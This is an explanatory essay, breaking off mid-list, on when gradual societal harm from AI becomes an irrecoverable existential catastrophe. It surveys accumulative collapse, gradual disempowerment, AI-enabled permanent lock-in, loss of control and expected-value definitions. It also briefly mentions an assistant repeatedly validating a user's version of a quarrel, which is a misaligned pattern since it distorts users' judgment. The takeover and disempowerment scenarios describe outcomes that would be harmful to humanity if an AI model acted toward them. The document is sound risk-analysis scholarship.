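# When accumulated societal damage from AI becomes irrecoverable and counts as an existential catastrophe

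## What it means for slow harm from AI to be existential

An existential catastrophe is an event or process that ends humanity or destroys most of the value its future could have had. Researchers distinguish it from a global catastrophe, which is very severe worldwide harm from which humanity may still recover. Most writing about existential catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) concerns sudden events, such as a machine far more capable than people seizing control. In a smaller and newer literature, researchers ask whether AI could lead to the same result slowly, as people lose skills, institutions weaken, power concentrates and societies come to depend on machines. Slow harm is hard to classify because, for most of its course, people are alive, many of them are comfortable, and they seem able to reverse it. Whether it is existential depends largely on whether they can actually reverse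 it.

### Why permanence carries the weight

The philosopher Toby Ord defined an existential catastrophe in 2020 as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Nick Bostrom, who introduced the term existential risk in 2002, had described outcomes that either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* gives both definitions, and neither requires that everyone die. The concept is still somewhat imprecise, and Greaves (2023) surveys several ways to make it more precise in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*.

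In a 2022 statute, now part of the U.S. Code, Congress defined global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that significantly harm or set back civilization at the global scale, and existential risk as the potential for human extinction. The second definition excludes a world in which people survive forever without any say over their future, which most philosophers in the field would call an existential catastrophe.

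Permanence makes a loss larger. The harm from a disaster that sets the world back a hundred years may be terrible, but it is limited to that period, while a loss that can never be undone also falls on every later generation. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) therefore separate the severity of a collapse from its reversibility. A collapse could last for centuries and still be recoverable, and two disasters with similar death tolls could lead to very different futures if only one left knowledge and the ability to organize intact. They list three permanent endpoints: extinction, irreversible collapse of civilization, and permanent disempowerment, in which people survive but lose meaningful influence over civilization's direction.

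Permanence is also the hardest part to establish, because fifty years without recovery does not prove that a society will never recover. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore ask anyone who claims irreversibility to explain why the realistic routes to recovery would stay closed. This is harder than showing that AI could do great damage, and the two main accounts of slow catastrophe approach it differently.

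### A slow route that ends in collapse

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, describes two routes to existential catastrophe. On the "decisive" route, an artificial superintelligence, a system well beyond human ability, causes one abrupt and overwhelming event. On the accumulative route, many smaller disruptions from ordinary AI systems build up and weaken society's resilience "until a triggering event causes unrecoverable collapse".

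The mechanism comes from systems analysis, the study of how connected parts produce behavior that none of them would produce alone. A local disturbance, such as a fault in one AI model, spreads through whatever depends on that model. The effects then compound, for instance when other systems build on the faulty output and enlarge the error. Near a critical threshold, a shock that society could once have absorbed pushes the whole system into a different state. Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries, but society tends to become more fragile and is less able to correct itself when each new shock arrives.

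A thought experiment set in 2040 illustrates how slow harm from AI could build into a catastrophe. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of global wealth. Fabricated media have made rational public discussion almost impossible, surveillance is everywhere, and criminals exploit household devices as entry points. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash financial markets that were already unstable, unrest follows, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order. Governments dealing with crises at home cannot coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

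Kasirzadeh's scenario shows how harms that look manageable one at a time could together cause widespread collapse, but it explains much less about why nobody could rebuild afterwards. It ends with recovery described as extremely challenging and irreversible collapse as a real possibility, which is weaker than the word "unrecoverable" in the definition. Kasirzadeh answers the objection that earlier civilizations collapsed without ending humanity's prospects by arguing that today's world is far more tightly connected. The paper also leaves to other work the task of evaluating the critical thresholds at which severe harm becomes existential, though it lists things that should inform them, including risk assessment, historical precedent, expert consensus and continuous monitoring.

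Harm from AI can build up for years and remain an ordinary, reversible social problem, so accumulation alone does not make it existential. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) use "accumulative" for harm that develops through repeated everyday use, such as when an assistant keeps validating a user's account of a quarrel until the user finds it hard to consider other interpretations. They want such harms taken as seriously as existential threats, but they do not assume that the two are equally severe.

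### A slow route without any collapse

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a process that can happen without anything breaking. It starts from the premise that economies, states and cultures serve human interests tolerably well for two reasons. People steer these systems deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and they also steer them without trying, because the systems cannot run without human work and cooperation. In the United States, labor has received about 60% of national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of output. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, some of whom can refuse an order.

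Gradual disempowerment is the slow loss of people's influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces human participation. Firms that keep people in charge of every decision lose business to firms that delegate to AI, and states face similar pressure from rival states. Once machines supply most of the labor, the tax base and the security forces, rulers have less reason to care what the population wants. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states as an existing example, since countries that live on income such as oil revenue depend less on taxing their citizens and tend to be less accountable to them. They add that losing influence in one area can lead to further losses in the others. All of this can happen through people and institutions following their local incentives, without any AI system plotting it.

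The process could end in what Kulveit and colleagues call absolute disempowerment, where people struggle to meet basic needs in a nominally rich economy. The milder version, relative disempowerment, is harder to classify under any definition. People may be wealthier than now, with less crime, better public services, and elections that still take place. Yet politicians rely on AI systems for advice on what to enact and even on what the law is, and citizens can no longer understand or effectively contest the decisions that govern them. Kulveit and colleagues regard the economic form of this as an enormous loss of human potential, even if living standards never fall below today's. Whether a reader agrees depends on how much of the future's value they think lies in people directing it, which economic data cannot settle.

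Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that both accounts model only the feedback that reinforces harm and leave out the opposition, conflict and reversal that AI would probably provoke. If so, some of these trajectories would turn around well before any point of no return.

A piece of bookkeeping from Sienicki and Sienicki shows how the two accounts differ. Let C be a civilization-scale catastrophe, and let Q be the probability of avoiding every permanent endpoint once C has happened. Then

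P(existential outcome) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(existential outcome without C).

Suppose, for illustration, that C has a probability of 10% and Q is 90%. The first term is then 1%. Kasirzadeh's scenario belongs in that term, which would shrink if the prospects of rebuilding were better. Relative disempowerment belongs in the last term, where there is no catastrophe to rebuild from, so we could know exactly how societies recover from collapse and still not know how likely relative disempowerment is.

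### Three candidate criteria

Three ways of drawing the line between severe and existential harm emerge from this literature.

Slow harm from AI is existential when it permanently closes off most of the valuable futures that humanity could otherwise have reached. Present misery is neither necessary nor sufficient, because the definition depends on which futures remain possible.

Slow harm from AI is existential when it causes unrecoverable collapse, meaning that the capacities that sustain civilization fail worldwide and the survivors can never restore them or build adequate substitutes. A society that still functions does not meet this test, even if its members have no say in how it is run.

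Slow harm from AI is existential when societies lose the ability to correct themselves, meaning they can no longer notice that something has gone wrong, agree that it has, and change course. This could happen to a society that is still prosperous. Harm that leaves a society in ruins is not existential if its members can still do these things.

The last criterion resembles a recent concern in work on everyday AI safety. In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) argue that the long-term question is whether AI, besides making its own mistakes, makes societies and organizations worse at noticing and correcting mistakes. They warn that an organization can keep human oversight on paper while losing the ability to scrutinize the AI's recommendations. The paper is a perspective article and does not estimate how common this is.

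The criteria can lead to very different conclusions about the same case, as a hypothetical example shows. A country hands its tax administration to an AI system because it is cheaper, faster and more consistent than the country's officials. Fifteen years later, revenue is up and evasion is down. The officials who understood how the assessments worked have retired, universities no longer train successors, and a small oversight board signs reports it cannot check.

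The country is fine by the collapse criterion, since nothing has collapsed. By the self-correction criterion it is in serious trouble, at least in this one function. If the system began to overtax one region or favor certain firms, the board would have no independent way to find out and nobody to replace the system. Whether the country has lost much of its potential depends on conditions outside the tax office. Its long-run prospects have hardly changed if it could hire inspectors from its neighbors and train its own within a decade. But if every country has done the same, and governments no longer need the cooperation of the people they tax, the loss might be large and lasting.

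If the system then fails, revenue stops, salaries go unpaid, and the country moves toward collapse. But everyone can finally see the fault, and the ministry starts calling its retired staff for help. The country may now be better able to correct itself than it was during the fifteen good years before the failure. A failure that brings a country closer to collapse can therefore also make it less likely to meet the other criterion, losing the ability to correct itself.

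One country's tax office is not an existential matter under any of the three criteria. A collapse must be global to qualify, as the EA Forum's *existential catastrophe* entry notes, and the other two criteria also concern humanity as a whole. The case is useful for testing the criteria because its small size makes their logic easy to see.

### What a claim of recovery has to contain

Could the country recover? The question has no answer until someone specifies four things.

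Whether a society has recovered depends on which functions are considered. If the ministry bought a second AI system, revenue could return within weeks, but the lost understanding would stay lost. Sienicki and Sienicki say an assessment of collapse should identify the functions of concern, measure how far they have fallen and state what would count as sufficient restoration. They do not require a copy of the old institutions, so a tax office that worked quite differently could be sufficient.

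How much a country recovers depends on who makes the repair. If the supplier repairs its own AI system, the country regains the service but not control over it. A repair that voters demand and officials carry out also restores some of that control.

Whether damage counts as irreversible depends on the deadline for recovery. That deadline could be a budget year, a working lifetime or ten generations, and the same country might miss the first but meet the second. Li and colleagues make a related point about slow harm in general, which is that measurements of it depend on the outcome, duration and baseline chosen. In practice, "irreversible" has to mean that recovery is impossible, or so improbable that people can ignore the chance of it for the purpose at hand.

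Whether damage is recoverable depends partly on what outside help is available. The ministry in the example can call on foreign inspectors, lenders and perhaps other AI systems. This matters a great deal for existential claims, because humanity as a whole has no neighbors to help it, as a country in trouble usually does. Evidence that single countries recover may therefore overstate the whole world's ability to recover if every country were in the same position.

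### The kinds of evidence

No single kind of evidence covers all four parts. Philosophical analysis can clarify which losses would be bad enough to count, but it cannot show that any of them will occur. Mathematical models can show under what assumptions a society fails to recover after the original pressure ends (hysteresis). Historical and archaeological records can show what recovered after past collapses and how long it took, but those societies had no AI and often had outside help.

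Data on political regimes come closer to the case of slow harm, since they can show how often democracies that eroded step by step later recovered. Studies of people who lose access to AI tools can measure whether skills return, but only in individuals and small groups and only during the study period. None of these records show whether AI would remove what past recoveries relied on, such as rulers' need for human labor and the survival of people who know how to do the work, so that question is left to arguments about causal mechanisms. Attempts to give advance warning through statistical signals, forecasts and official tests can show how early and how reliably anyone could tell that recovery was becoming impossible.

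## Philosophical definitions: permanent loss of potential and of expected value

Whether a slow decline counts as an existential catastrophe depends on what humanity would have to lose and how certain it must be that the loss is final. Some philosophers define an existential catastrophe as the loss of humanity's potential, meaning the futures still open to it. Others define it as the loss of most of the future's expected value, which is the average value of the possible futures, weighted by their probabilities. The two definitions agree about extinction but differ when a society has declined and still has some chance of recovering, which is the usual situation in a slow decline.

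### Definitions by potential

Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, tightened the 2002 definition. Extinction now counts only if it is premature, and the potential at stake is "for desirable future development". Bostrom sorts the outcomes into four classes. Humanity may go extinct early, or it may survive but stagnate, never reaching technological maturity, a level of productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. It may also reach maturity in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed", or reach it without such flaws but later ruin its prospects.

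Much of the slow harm that people fear from AI would belong in the flawed class, since a society run by very capable machines could be technologically advanced. Bostrom calls a future dismally flawed if it contains only a small part of the value it could have contained, and irremediably flawed if nobody can feasibly put it right afterwards. One example is a world in which machines have replaced biological minds but are not conscious, so nobody enjoys its great wealth. Bostrom considers even a delay of several million years brief if humanity ends up on a good track, so a thousand-year decline that then reversed would fall far short of qualifying.

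In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) describes losing our potential as "getting locked into a bad set of futures". That could be a world without humans, a world without civilization, or a dystopia in which civilization is intact but stuck in a terrible form. In the second chapter, Ord takes potential to mean everything humanity could eventually achieve, including by means nobody has invented yet. Because this includes what people might achieve after a setback, Ord treats any reduction in potential as permanent.

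*Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* notes that an existential catastrophe in Ord's sense may leave "some remote chance of recovery", as long as the greater part of our potential is gone and very little remains. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that an existential catastrophe closes off our best futures. If a society might still recover, its best futures are still open, and it is unclear in what sense it has lost them.

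### The move to expected value

Cotton-Barratt and Ord had already raised this problem in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (2015). They imagine a totalitarian regime that takes control of the Earth and leaves humanity only a slight chance of ever escaping. Bostrom's definition does not settle whether this is an existential catastrophe. Excluding it would leave out the kind of event that people want to avoid for the same reasons as extinction, but including it would be odd if humanity did escape, because the loss would not have been permanent. They conclude that potential "isn't binary" and propose defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value.

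On this definition, humanity can recover from an existential catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call an event that greatly raises expected value an existential eucatastrophe, and escape from the regime would be one. If escape instead became impossible, humanity would have suffered two existential catastrophes, the first when it entered the regime and the second when it lost its remaining chance of leaving. So a slow decline could already be an existential catastrophe while recovery is still possible, if recovery is unlikely enough.

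Greaves, whose survey of these definitions appeared in *The Monist* in 2024, gives the idea a precise form. On her preferred definition, an event is an existential catastrophe if it permanently destroys a large fraction of humanity's expected value. Leaving permanence aside for the moment, an event C qualifies when

E[V, p] − E[V, p_C] > α × (E[V, p] − E[V, p_X]).

Here V is the value of a whole possible history of the world, and E[V, p] is the average of V over all possible histories, weighted by their probabilities p. Greaves uses evidential probabilities, which are those an evaluator's evidence supports at a given time. Adjusting p on the supposition that C happens gives p_C, and adjusting it on the supposition that humanity goes extinct immediately and painlessly gives p_X. The left side is the expected value that C removes, and the bracket on the right is the expected value that extinction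 would remove.

The remaining term, α, is the fraction that counts as large. Greaves suggests 90% but says 50% would also be reasonable. She accepts this vagueness because she thinks the concept of existential catastrophe is vague in the same way.

One advantage of comparing C with extinction is that only differences in value matter, so nobody has to decide which history has zero value. The comparison also leaves out value unrelated to humanity, such as the happiness of aliens we never meet. But it assumes that early extinction would be enormously bad, which some views in population ethics deny. Greaves accepts that people who hold those views would need a different benchmark.

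### A decline with an uncertain recovery

Suppose, for example, the whole world has declined and will recover with probability r. Let the expected value of the future be 1 if the world recovers, 0.05 if it does not, and 0 for extinction, and assume the value was 1 before the decline. The expected value after the decline is then r + 0.05(1 − r), a loss of 0.95(1 − r).

The decline is existential if r is below about 47% when α is 0.5, but only if r is below about 5% when α is 0.9. A world with a 30% chance of recovering has therefore suffered an existential catastrophe if α is 0.5 but not if it is 0.9, and no further fact about that world would settle which value is right.

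The value of the future without recovery matters just as much. Call it v. The decline is existential when r is below 1 − α/(1 − v), which gives these limits:

| Value of the future without recovery (v) | Existential at α = 0.5 if r is below | Existential at α = 0.9 if r is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% |
| 0.05 | 47% | 5% |
| 0.3 | 29% | never |
| 0.6 | never | never |

The bottom rows are relevant to relative disempowerment, in which people live well but have lost their influence over the economy and the state. Someone who thinks most of a good future's value comes from comfortable lives might set v at 0.6, and the change would then not be existential even if it could never be reversed. Someone who thinks most of the value comes from people directing their own affairs might set v at 0.05, and whether the change is existential would then depend on the chance of recovery.

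### An escape hatch, and the best future still possible

Greaves tests the definitions on imaginary cases. In *Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch*, a totalitarian regime takes over the world, and its structure and technology make it very likely to last until humanity dies out. There is around a 1% chance that somebody will overthrow it. Greaves thinks this chance is good to have, but too small to stop the takeover from being an existential catastrophe. The formula gives the same result if we assign the lasting dictatorship a value of 0.05. The loss is then 0.95 × 0.99, or about 94%, which is large enough to count as an existential catastrophe at either value of α.

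The same case counts against defining potential as the value of the best future still possible, a natural reading that Ord considers in a note. Under the dictatorship, the best possible future is one in which the regime falls and humanity flourishes, so potential in this sense has hardly dropped.

Greaves also rejects it on the more general ground that perhaps nothing ever becomes strictly impossible. Even after extinction, a quantum fluctuation could in principle restore humanity down to the last atom. We might reply that this possibility is absurd and that only live ones should count, but live possibilities differ from bare ones in their probability. Once the definition includes probabilities, it is natural to use all of them, which leads back to expected value.

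Ord considers another reading, on which potential is the expected value of the future if humanity follows the best policy available to it. Greaves rejects this reading, arguing that many of the scenarios that worry people are catastrophes precisely because nobody expects humanity to act well in them. Her objection applies to gradual disempowerment. People might be able to take back control if they all stopped delegating to machines at the same time, in which case they would have lost very little on the best-policy reading. But if competition between firms and between states makes this very unlikely, they have lost a great deal on the expected-value reading. The size of the loss therefore depends on how likely a society is to reverse its decline, not just on whether it could.

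Closing the hatch counts as a second existential catastrophe only if the chance of escape was high enough beforehand. With a 1% chance of escape, the expected value under the dictatorship is about 0.06, and closing the hatch reduces it to 0.05. This removes only about a sixth of the remaining expected value, so it would not be a second existential catastrophe. With a 20% chance of escape, closing the hatch would reduce expected value from 0.24 to 0.05, a loss of nearly 80%, which would count as a second existential catastrophe at α = 0.5.

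### A lock-in that nobody knows about

In *Secret lock-in*, a dictatorship takes over the world and life becomes grim for almost everyone. A resistance movement forms, and people reasonably hope to overthrow the regime within their lifetimes. But powerful AI has made the regime permanent, and only the regime's inner core knows this. Greaves's intuition is that the existential catastrophe happens when the dictatorship takes over. If the resistance later discovered the truth, they would only be learning of a catastrophe that had already happened.

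The obvious way of using probabilities gives a different answer. Suppose the evidence available to the resistance supports a 20% chance that the regime is permanent. If the future is worth 0.05 under a permanent regime and 1 otherwise, its expected value is 0.81. If someone then finds documents proving that the regime is permanent, updating on them in the ordinary way, which philosophers call conditioning, lowers the expected value to 0.05. The discovery would remove about 94% of the expected value and would itself be an existential catastrophe.

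Greaves thinks one could accept that result, but she would prefer to avoid it. She therefore adjusts the probabilities by counterfactual imaging, which considers only what an event would bring about. Finding the documents would not make the regime any more permanent. The probability of permanence stays at 20% and the expected value at 0.81, so the discovery is not a catastrophe.

Another solution is to use objective chances, which are probabilities that hold in the world regardless of what anyone knows. In *Secret lock-in*, the chance that the regime will fall is close to zero from the takeover onwards, so the loss occurs then and the discovery causes no further loss. Cotton-Barratt and Ord chose objective probabilities for this reason, as one of them explained in an online discussion of *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*. The same author suggested that readers who distrust the word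 "objective" could imagine an outside observer who is well but not perfectly informed.

It is hard to say which chances these are. Greaves argues that they cannot come from fundamental physics, because if physics is deterministic, the actual future always had a probability of 1 and no event ever changes the expected value. They would have to come from a higher-level description of the world. We use one when we say that a fair coin has an even chance of landing heads, and President Kennedy used one when he put the chance of all-out nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". But there are many higher-level descriptions, from chemistry to social science, and it is unclear which one should count. Greaves leans towards evidential probabilities because they avoid this complication, but says that others could reasonably choose differently.

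Evidential probabilities create a different problem when the catastrophe is already known. If a permanent takeover happened in 2010 and everyone has known about it since, an evaluator in 2023 already has it in their evidence. Supposing that it happened doesn't change the expected value they assign to the future, so the takeover seems not to count as an existential catastrophe. One answer Greaves offers is to use the probabilities from before the takeover. Assessing a slow decline requires the same precaution, because if each generation starts from its own evidence, it treats earlier losses as given and finds only a small further loss.

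The size of the loss also depends on how the event is described. Given the evidence in the example, the event "a dictatorship takes over" reduces the future's expected value by about 19%, because the regime will probably fall. The event "a dictatorship takes over that nobody can ever remove" reduces it by 95%. Similarly, "governments hand most of their administration to AI" is a different event from "governments hand most of their administration to AI and can never take it back", so an argument that the second would be existential does not show that the first would be.

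### A huge loss that ends

Greaves's third case, *Short-lived astronomical suffering*, is deliberately unrealistic. In the 21st century, a powerful sadist creates people who live in unrelieved torture, and they outnumber everyone expected to live after 2200. They have no descendants, the sadist dies, and life returns to normal after 2200.

If there are enough victims, this could reduce expected value by as much as extinction would. The formula alone would therefore count it as an existential catastrophe, even though the world fully recovers. Greaves adds "permanent" to her definition to exclude such cases. She sees this as focusing on the catastrophes people actually worry about, all of which would lower welfare throughout the future, but it makes the definition slightly less simple and general.

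Greaves describes a test that largely resolves the apparent conflict between requiring permanence and counting a dictatorship that might be reversed. The test is whether, for every later date, the future from that date onwards has lost a large fraction of its expected value. In the sadist's case, nothing is lost from 2200 onwards. In the dictatorship, as seen from the moment of the takeover, the future from every later date has lost about 94% of its expected value. The loss is permanent in the sense that it extends over all later periods, although someone might still reverse it.

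The extra condition makes little difference for most slow harm from AI. If humanity's future is very long, a temporary decline would have to be extraordinarily severe to destroy half of its value.

### Ten small steps

Both accounts of slow catastrophe from AI involve many changes, each of which may look tolerable. The accumulative pathway that Kasirzadeh describes ends with a triggering event, but gradual disempowerment may have none. This is a problem for any definition that requires a single event to cross a threshold.

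Suppose a decline has ten steps, each of which removes 15% of the remaining expected value of humanity's future. After the tenth step, about 20% of the original value is left (0.85^10). Humanity has lost about 80% of that value, but each step was far below the 50% and 90% thresholds, so no existential catastrophe has happened if only single events can qualify.

Ord seems willing to accept something like this. In the same chapter of *The Precipice*, he grants that many smaller events could add up to a terrible outcome, but he uses the word "catastrophe" only for outcomes caused by a single decisive event. By this definition, if people spent the future harming one another, or never did anything worthwhile, the result could be dreadful without being an existential catastrophe.

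However, the decisive event does not have to be dramatic or quick. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes Ord's view that an existential catastrophe from climate change would happen at the point of no return, which could come long before the worst damage. Ord would also count an irrevocable decision to give up further technological progress. He compares it with parents choosing not to educate a child, where nobody suffers at the time but most of the child's prospects may be gone. Ord's account can therefore handle slow harm that becomes irreversible at a particular moment, but it has trouble with harm spread over, say, ten steps that each remove a little of humanity's potential.

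One of the definitions that Greaves sets out, though not the one she prefers, does not need to identify an event at all. It uses objective chances and compares two dates. An existential catastrophe occurs between t1 and t2 when

E[V, p_t1] − E[V, p_t2] > α × (value of humanity's future as of t1),

where p_t1 and p_t2 are the chances at the two dates, and extinction again sets the baseline for the value on the right. Applied to the ten steps, this gives the verdict that most people would probably want, at least at α = 0.5. The total loss passes 50% at the fifth step, when about 44% of the original value remains. At α = 0.9 even ten steps are too few, and it would take fifteen.

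Comparing dates also produces odd results. Steps six to ten remove about 56% of what was left after step five, so at α = 0.5 the same decline contains two successive existential catastrophes. And if the interval can be any length, it may combine unrelated losses. Anyone who uses this definition to call slow harm from AI existential should therefore state the two dates and how much of the loss between them is due to AI.

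Greaves's preferred definition might also cover the ten steps, if the whole process can count as C. She finds it natural to use "event" in a fairly demanding sense, in which not every set of possible worlds counts as an event. Ten steps that each make the next more likely are a better candidate for a single event than ten unrelated misfortunes.

The links between steps also affect when the loss happens. The arithmetic above assumes that earlier steps had not made later ones likely. Suppose instead that after the first step there is a 90% chance that the other nine will follow, and otherwise the decline stops. Expected value then falls immediately to 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.85, or about 0.26. The first step is Ord's point of no return in terms of expected value, because the future loses nearly three quarters of its original expected value then, when almost nothing has visibly changed.

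So a process that looks gradual may involve a sudden loss of expected value. If the feedback that Kulveit and colleagues describe between the economy, the state and culture is strong enough, the existential catastrophe could happen early, and noticeable harm could come decades later. If societies instead have a real opportunity to stop the process at every step, the loss is spread out, and only a comparison over a long interval will reveal it.

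### Whether "potential" has any agreed content

Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, objects that no "facts of the matter" settle what potential means. A transhumanist, who wants people to use technology to overcome their biological limits, may see potential in terms of growth and information processing. An anarcho-primitivist may think that humanity will reach its full potential only by returning to hunting and gathering. Others would measure progress by happiness. These people could agree on every prediction about what AI will do to industrial society and still disagree about whether the result would be a catastrophe or an improvement.

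Torres adds two cases meant as counterexamples to the usual definitions. In one, our descendants evolve into a wiser and kinder species. *Homo sapiens* is then extinct, which would be an existential catastrophe if the term simply meant the end of our species, but nothing bad seems to have happened. In the other, someone uploads the mind of a religious extremist to a computer. The upload copies itself, and the copies become superintelligent, destroy humanity, and then colonize the cosmos and live happily. Earth-originating intelligent life has survived and, by transhumanist standards, done very well, so Bostrom's definition appears not to count the killing of everyone alive as an existential catastrophe. Torres tentatively suggests defining the term by what happens to our present population or any future population we care about.

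The first case is fairly easy to answer because Bostrom's definition refers to intelligent life rather than one species, and Ord extends "humanity" to any new moral agents we give rise to. *Are existential risks just about humanity* notes that Ord sometimes writes "humanity (or our descendants)". The second case is harder because it depends on whether the extremists' happy future is a good one, which a wider definition of humanity does not help decide.

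Bostrom concedes that existential risk is a partly evaluative concept, like democracy, because two of the four classes, flawed realization and later ruination, depend on value judgments. Such concepts can still have clear cases. His example is a small population that barely survives in a wrecked ecosystem while great technological capabilities go unused, which nearly everyone would regard as a dismal use of humanity's potential.

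Switching to expected value shifts the disagreement to V. Cotton-Barratt and Ord say that value means whatever we care about, and in the discussion of *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* one of them confirmed that this was deliberately subjective. In the table above, raising v from 0.05 to 0.6 turns an existential catastrophe into something that could never be one. Torres is right that there is no neutral test, at least for futures in which people are comfortable but powerless.

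Bostrom also gives a reply that is more helpful for slow harm. If we are unsure what is valuable, we have a reason to preserve our ability to recognize value and to steer the future accordingly. A transhumanist and an advocate of gross national happiness can both accept this, since either might be wrong. People who define existential catastrophe by value therefore also have a reason to care about a society's capacity for self-correction. The argument is less persuasive to someone who is certain what the best future is.

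Torres also objects that "permanent" is too strong, because it seems to exclude a civilization that is crippled for a billion years and then recovers. Bostrom can call millions of years brief because the future he has in mind is much longer. But if humanity never leaves the Earth, and the Earth stays habitable for another billion years, a decline that left almost nothing of value for 900 million of those years would destroy about 90% of the future. The expected-value formula gives the right result here, since it depends only on how much is lost. Greaves's added requirement of permanence may reintroduce the problem, because the loss ends when civilization recovers.

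### Whether there is a line at all

*The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) uses existential catastrophe as a "natural boundary" between strict loss of control over AI, which is permanent and affects all of humanity, and bounded forms, which people can ultimately reverse. Cooper, posting as Arepo (2022), argues in *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions* that there is little reason to believe in such a boundary. Cooper holds that categories should mark differences in kind, such as the one between plants and animals, while recoverable and unrecoverable states differ by degree, like hills and mountains. On this view, every serious setback changes humanity's long-run chances by some amount, and even the 2008 financial crisis carried some risk of premature extinction.

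In the worked example with α = 0.5, a world with a 48% chance of recovery has not suffered an existential catastrophe, but a world with a 46% chance has. Their expected values differ by less than 0.02, so it would be strange to treat them very differently.

Arepo adds that if "unrecoverable" means having a low probability of success, we may already be in an unrecoverable state, because on some assumptions the risk of premature extinction is high enough to give the future a low expected value. It is also hard to imagine a real dictatorship or resource shortage so complete that someone who cared only about expected value would give up on escaping it.

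Greaves's definition addresses the worry that an existential catastrophe has already happened. Her condition depends on how much an event reduces the prospects we had, so poor prospects alone are not a catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki also treat irreversibility as a probability, and they point out that it is an assessment, not a physical measurement.

Arepo seems to be right on the main point. A line at 50% or 90% is a convention, like the blood pressure at which doctors diagnose hypertension. Such conventions can still be useful. As Bostrom observes, societies usually deal with dangers by waiting to see what happens and then improving their defenses, which does not work if there is no opportunity to learn from failure. Where recovery is very unlikely, people have to act beforehand. But the word "existential" leaves out a lot of information unless r, v and α are given with it. Two people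 who agree that a decline has a 30% chance of reversing may argue over the label when they disagree only about α.

Arepo also complains that writers use "recovery" for anything from rebuilding industry to regaining a space program that could colonize other worlds. On an expected-value definition, recovery means regaining most of the lost expected value. A society could rebuild all its industry without recovering in this sense, for instance if the factories served only a small ruling group. Nobody can observe expected value, so researchers who study actual recoveries have to measure a substitute, such as population, output, skills or democratic institutions, and argue that it is good enough.

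## Two rival tests: unrecoverable collapse and lost capacity for self-correction

The other two criteria depend on the state of a society, which people can observe more directly than the expected value of its future. The collapse test concerns what a society still has, and the self-correction test concerns whether its members can still correct their mistakes. A society could pass both tests and still have a future that most people would call terrible.

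### What a collapse removes

The anthropologist Joseph Tainter defined collapse as a rapid and significant loss of an established level of social and political complexity. *Theories and Models* (Roman, 2023) lists signs of this complexity that decline or disappear, including specialized occupations, social ranks, elites who coordinate the economy and the state, the rule of law, monumental buildings, trade, flows of information, and a single government over a large territory.

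This definition fits slow harm from AI badly. It requires the loss to be rapid, so a decline over two centuries might not qualify. It also doesn't specify who must supply the complexity. If machines took over the specialized work, trading and record-keeping, most of the signs on the list could stay high while people did less and less. Losing complexity is also not always bad, since people might not miss the ranks and monuments they gave up.

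Sienicki and Sienicki define collapse in a way that better suits an existential test, as a large and persistent decline in the organizational, technological, economic and institutional capacities that sustain today's global civilization. Organization is worth listing separately because a society may keep its equipment, experts and knowledge but still be unable to bring them together where they are needed. Such a collapse is existential only if the loss is permanent and destroys or drastically reduces humanity's long-term potential.

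Even a collapse that has lasted for centuries may not count as permanent. Suppose the survivors have a 10% chance in each century of starting a lasting recovery. If they don't die out first, the chance that they still haven't recovered is 59% after 500 years but only about 4% after 3,000 years, and they will almost certainly recover eventually. If the chance instead starts at 10% but halves every century, perhaps because knowledge keeps decaying, the chance that they ever recover is only about 19%.

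The two situations would look much alike for a long time. The probability of five centuries without recovery is 59% in the first and 82% in the second, so even that long a wait would favor the second by only about 1.4 to 1. To tell them apart, we would need to know how the survivors' ability to rebuild was changing.

Roman argues that societies had usually survived earlier droughts, invasions or revolts like the ones historians often blame for their collapse. Barbarians had attacked Rome's frontier many times, and earthquakes had struck Minoan Crete before. Historians therefore have to explain why the society had become so fragile. In Kasirzadeh's 2040 scenario, for example, the cyberattack on the power grids does little to explain the collapse without the earlier harms that had weakened society's capacity for self-correction.

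On that account, losing self-correction is one cause of collapse. The idea that this loss could be a catastrophe even without collapse comes instead from political philosophy.

### The case for being able to undo mistakes

In *The open society and its enemies revisited*, the philosopher Karl Popper (1988) argued that political theorists since Plato had been wrong to ask "Who should rule?" and should instead ask how to set up a state so that people can get rid of bad rulers without violence. He valued a majority's power to dismiss the government because it limits the harm a bad ruler can do, and did not claim that majorities are usually right. In an essay for Der Spiegel (1987), he even said that there are only two forms of state, those in which people can remove a government without bloodshed and those in which they cannot.

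In a passage from *The Beginning of Infinity*, reprinted in Thousand Nations' *Part of Every Bad Political Doctrine in History* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that we should judge systems of government by their ability to remove bad leaders and policies rather than their ability to choose good ones. His premise is fallibilism, which he explains in Nautilus' *David Deutsch Explains Why It’s Good To Be Wrong* (2015) as the view that everything people attempt is subject to error. If that is true, every arrangement will contain mistakes, including the ones we are proudest of, and a great deal depends on whether people can find and fix them.

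A Thousand Nations, a blog about competition between governments, comments that democracy is very good at removing bad leaders but terrible at removing bad policies. Dependence on AI is more like a policy than a ruler, because voters could dismiss a government and find that its successor needs the same systems.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, apply a related idea to humanity as a whole. Most writers on loss of control mean that people can no longer constrain an AI system. Chin and colleagues instead define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals, whose outcome is not a foregone conclusion, and to achieve them reliably. This takes four things:

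- People must be able to set goals and change them.
- They need a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening.
- They need enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way.
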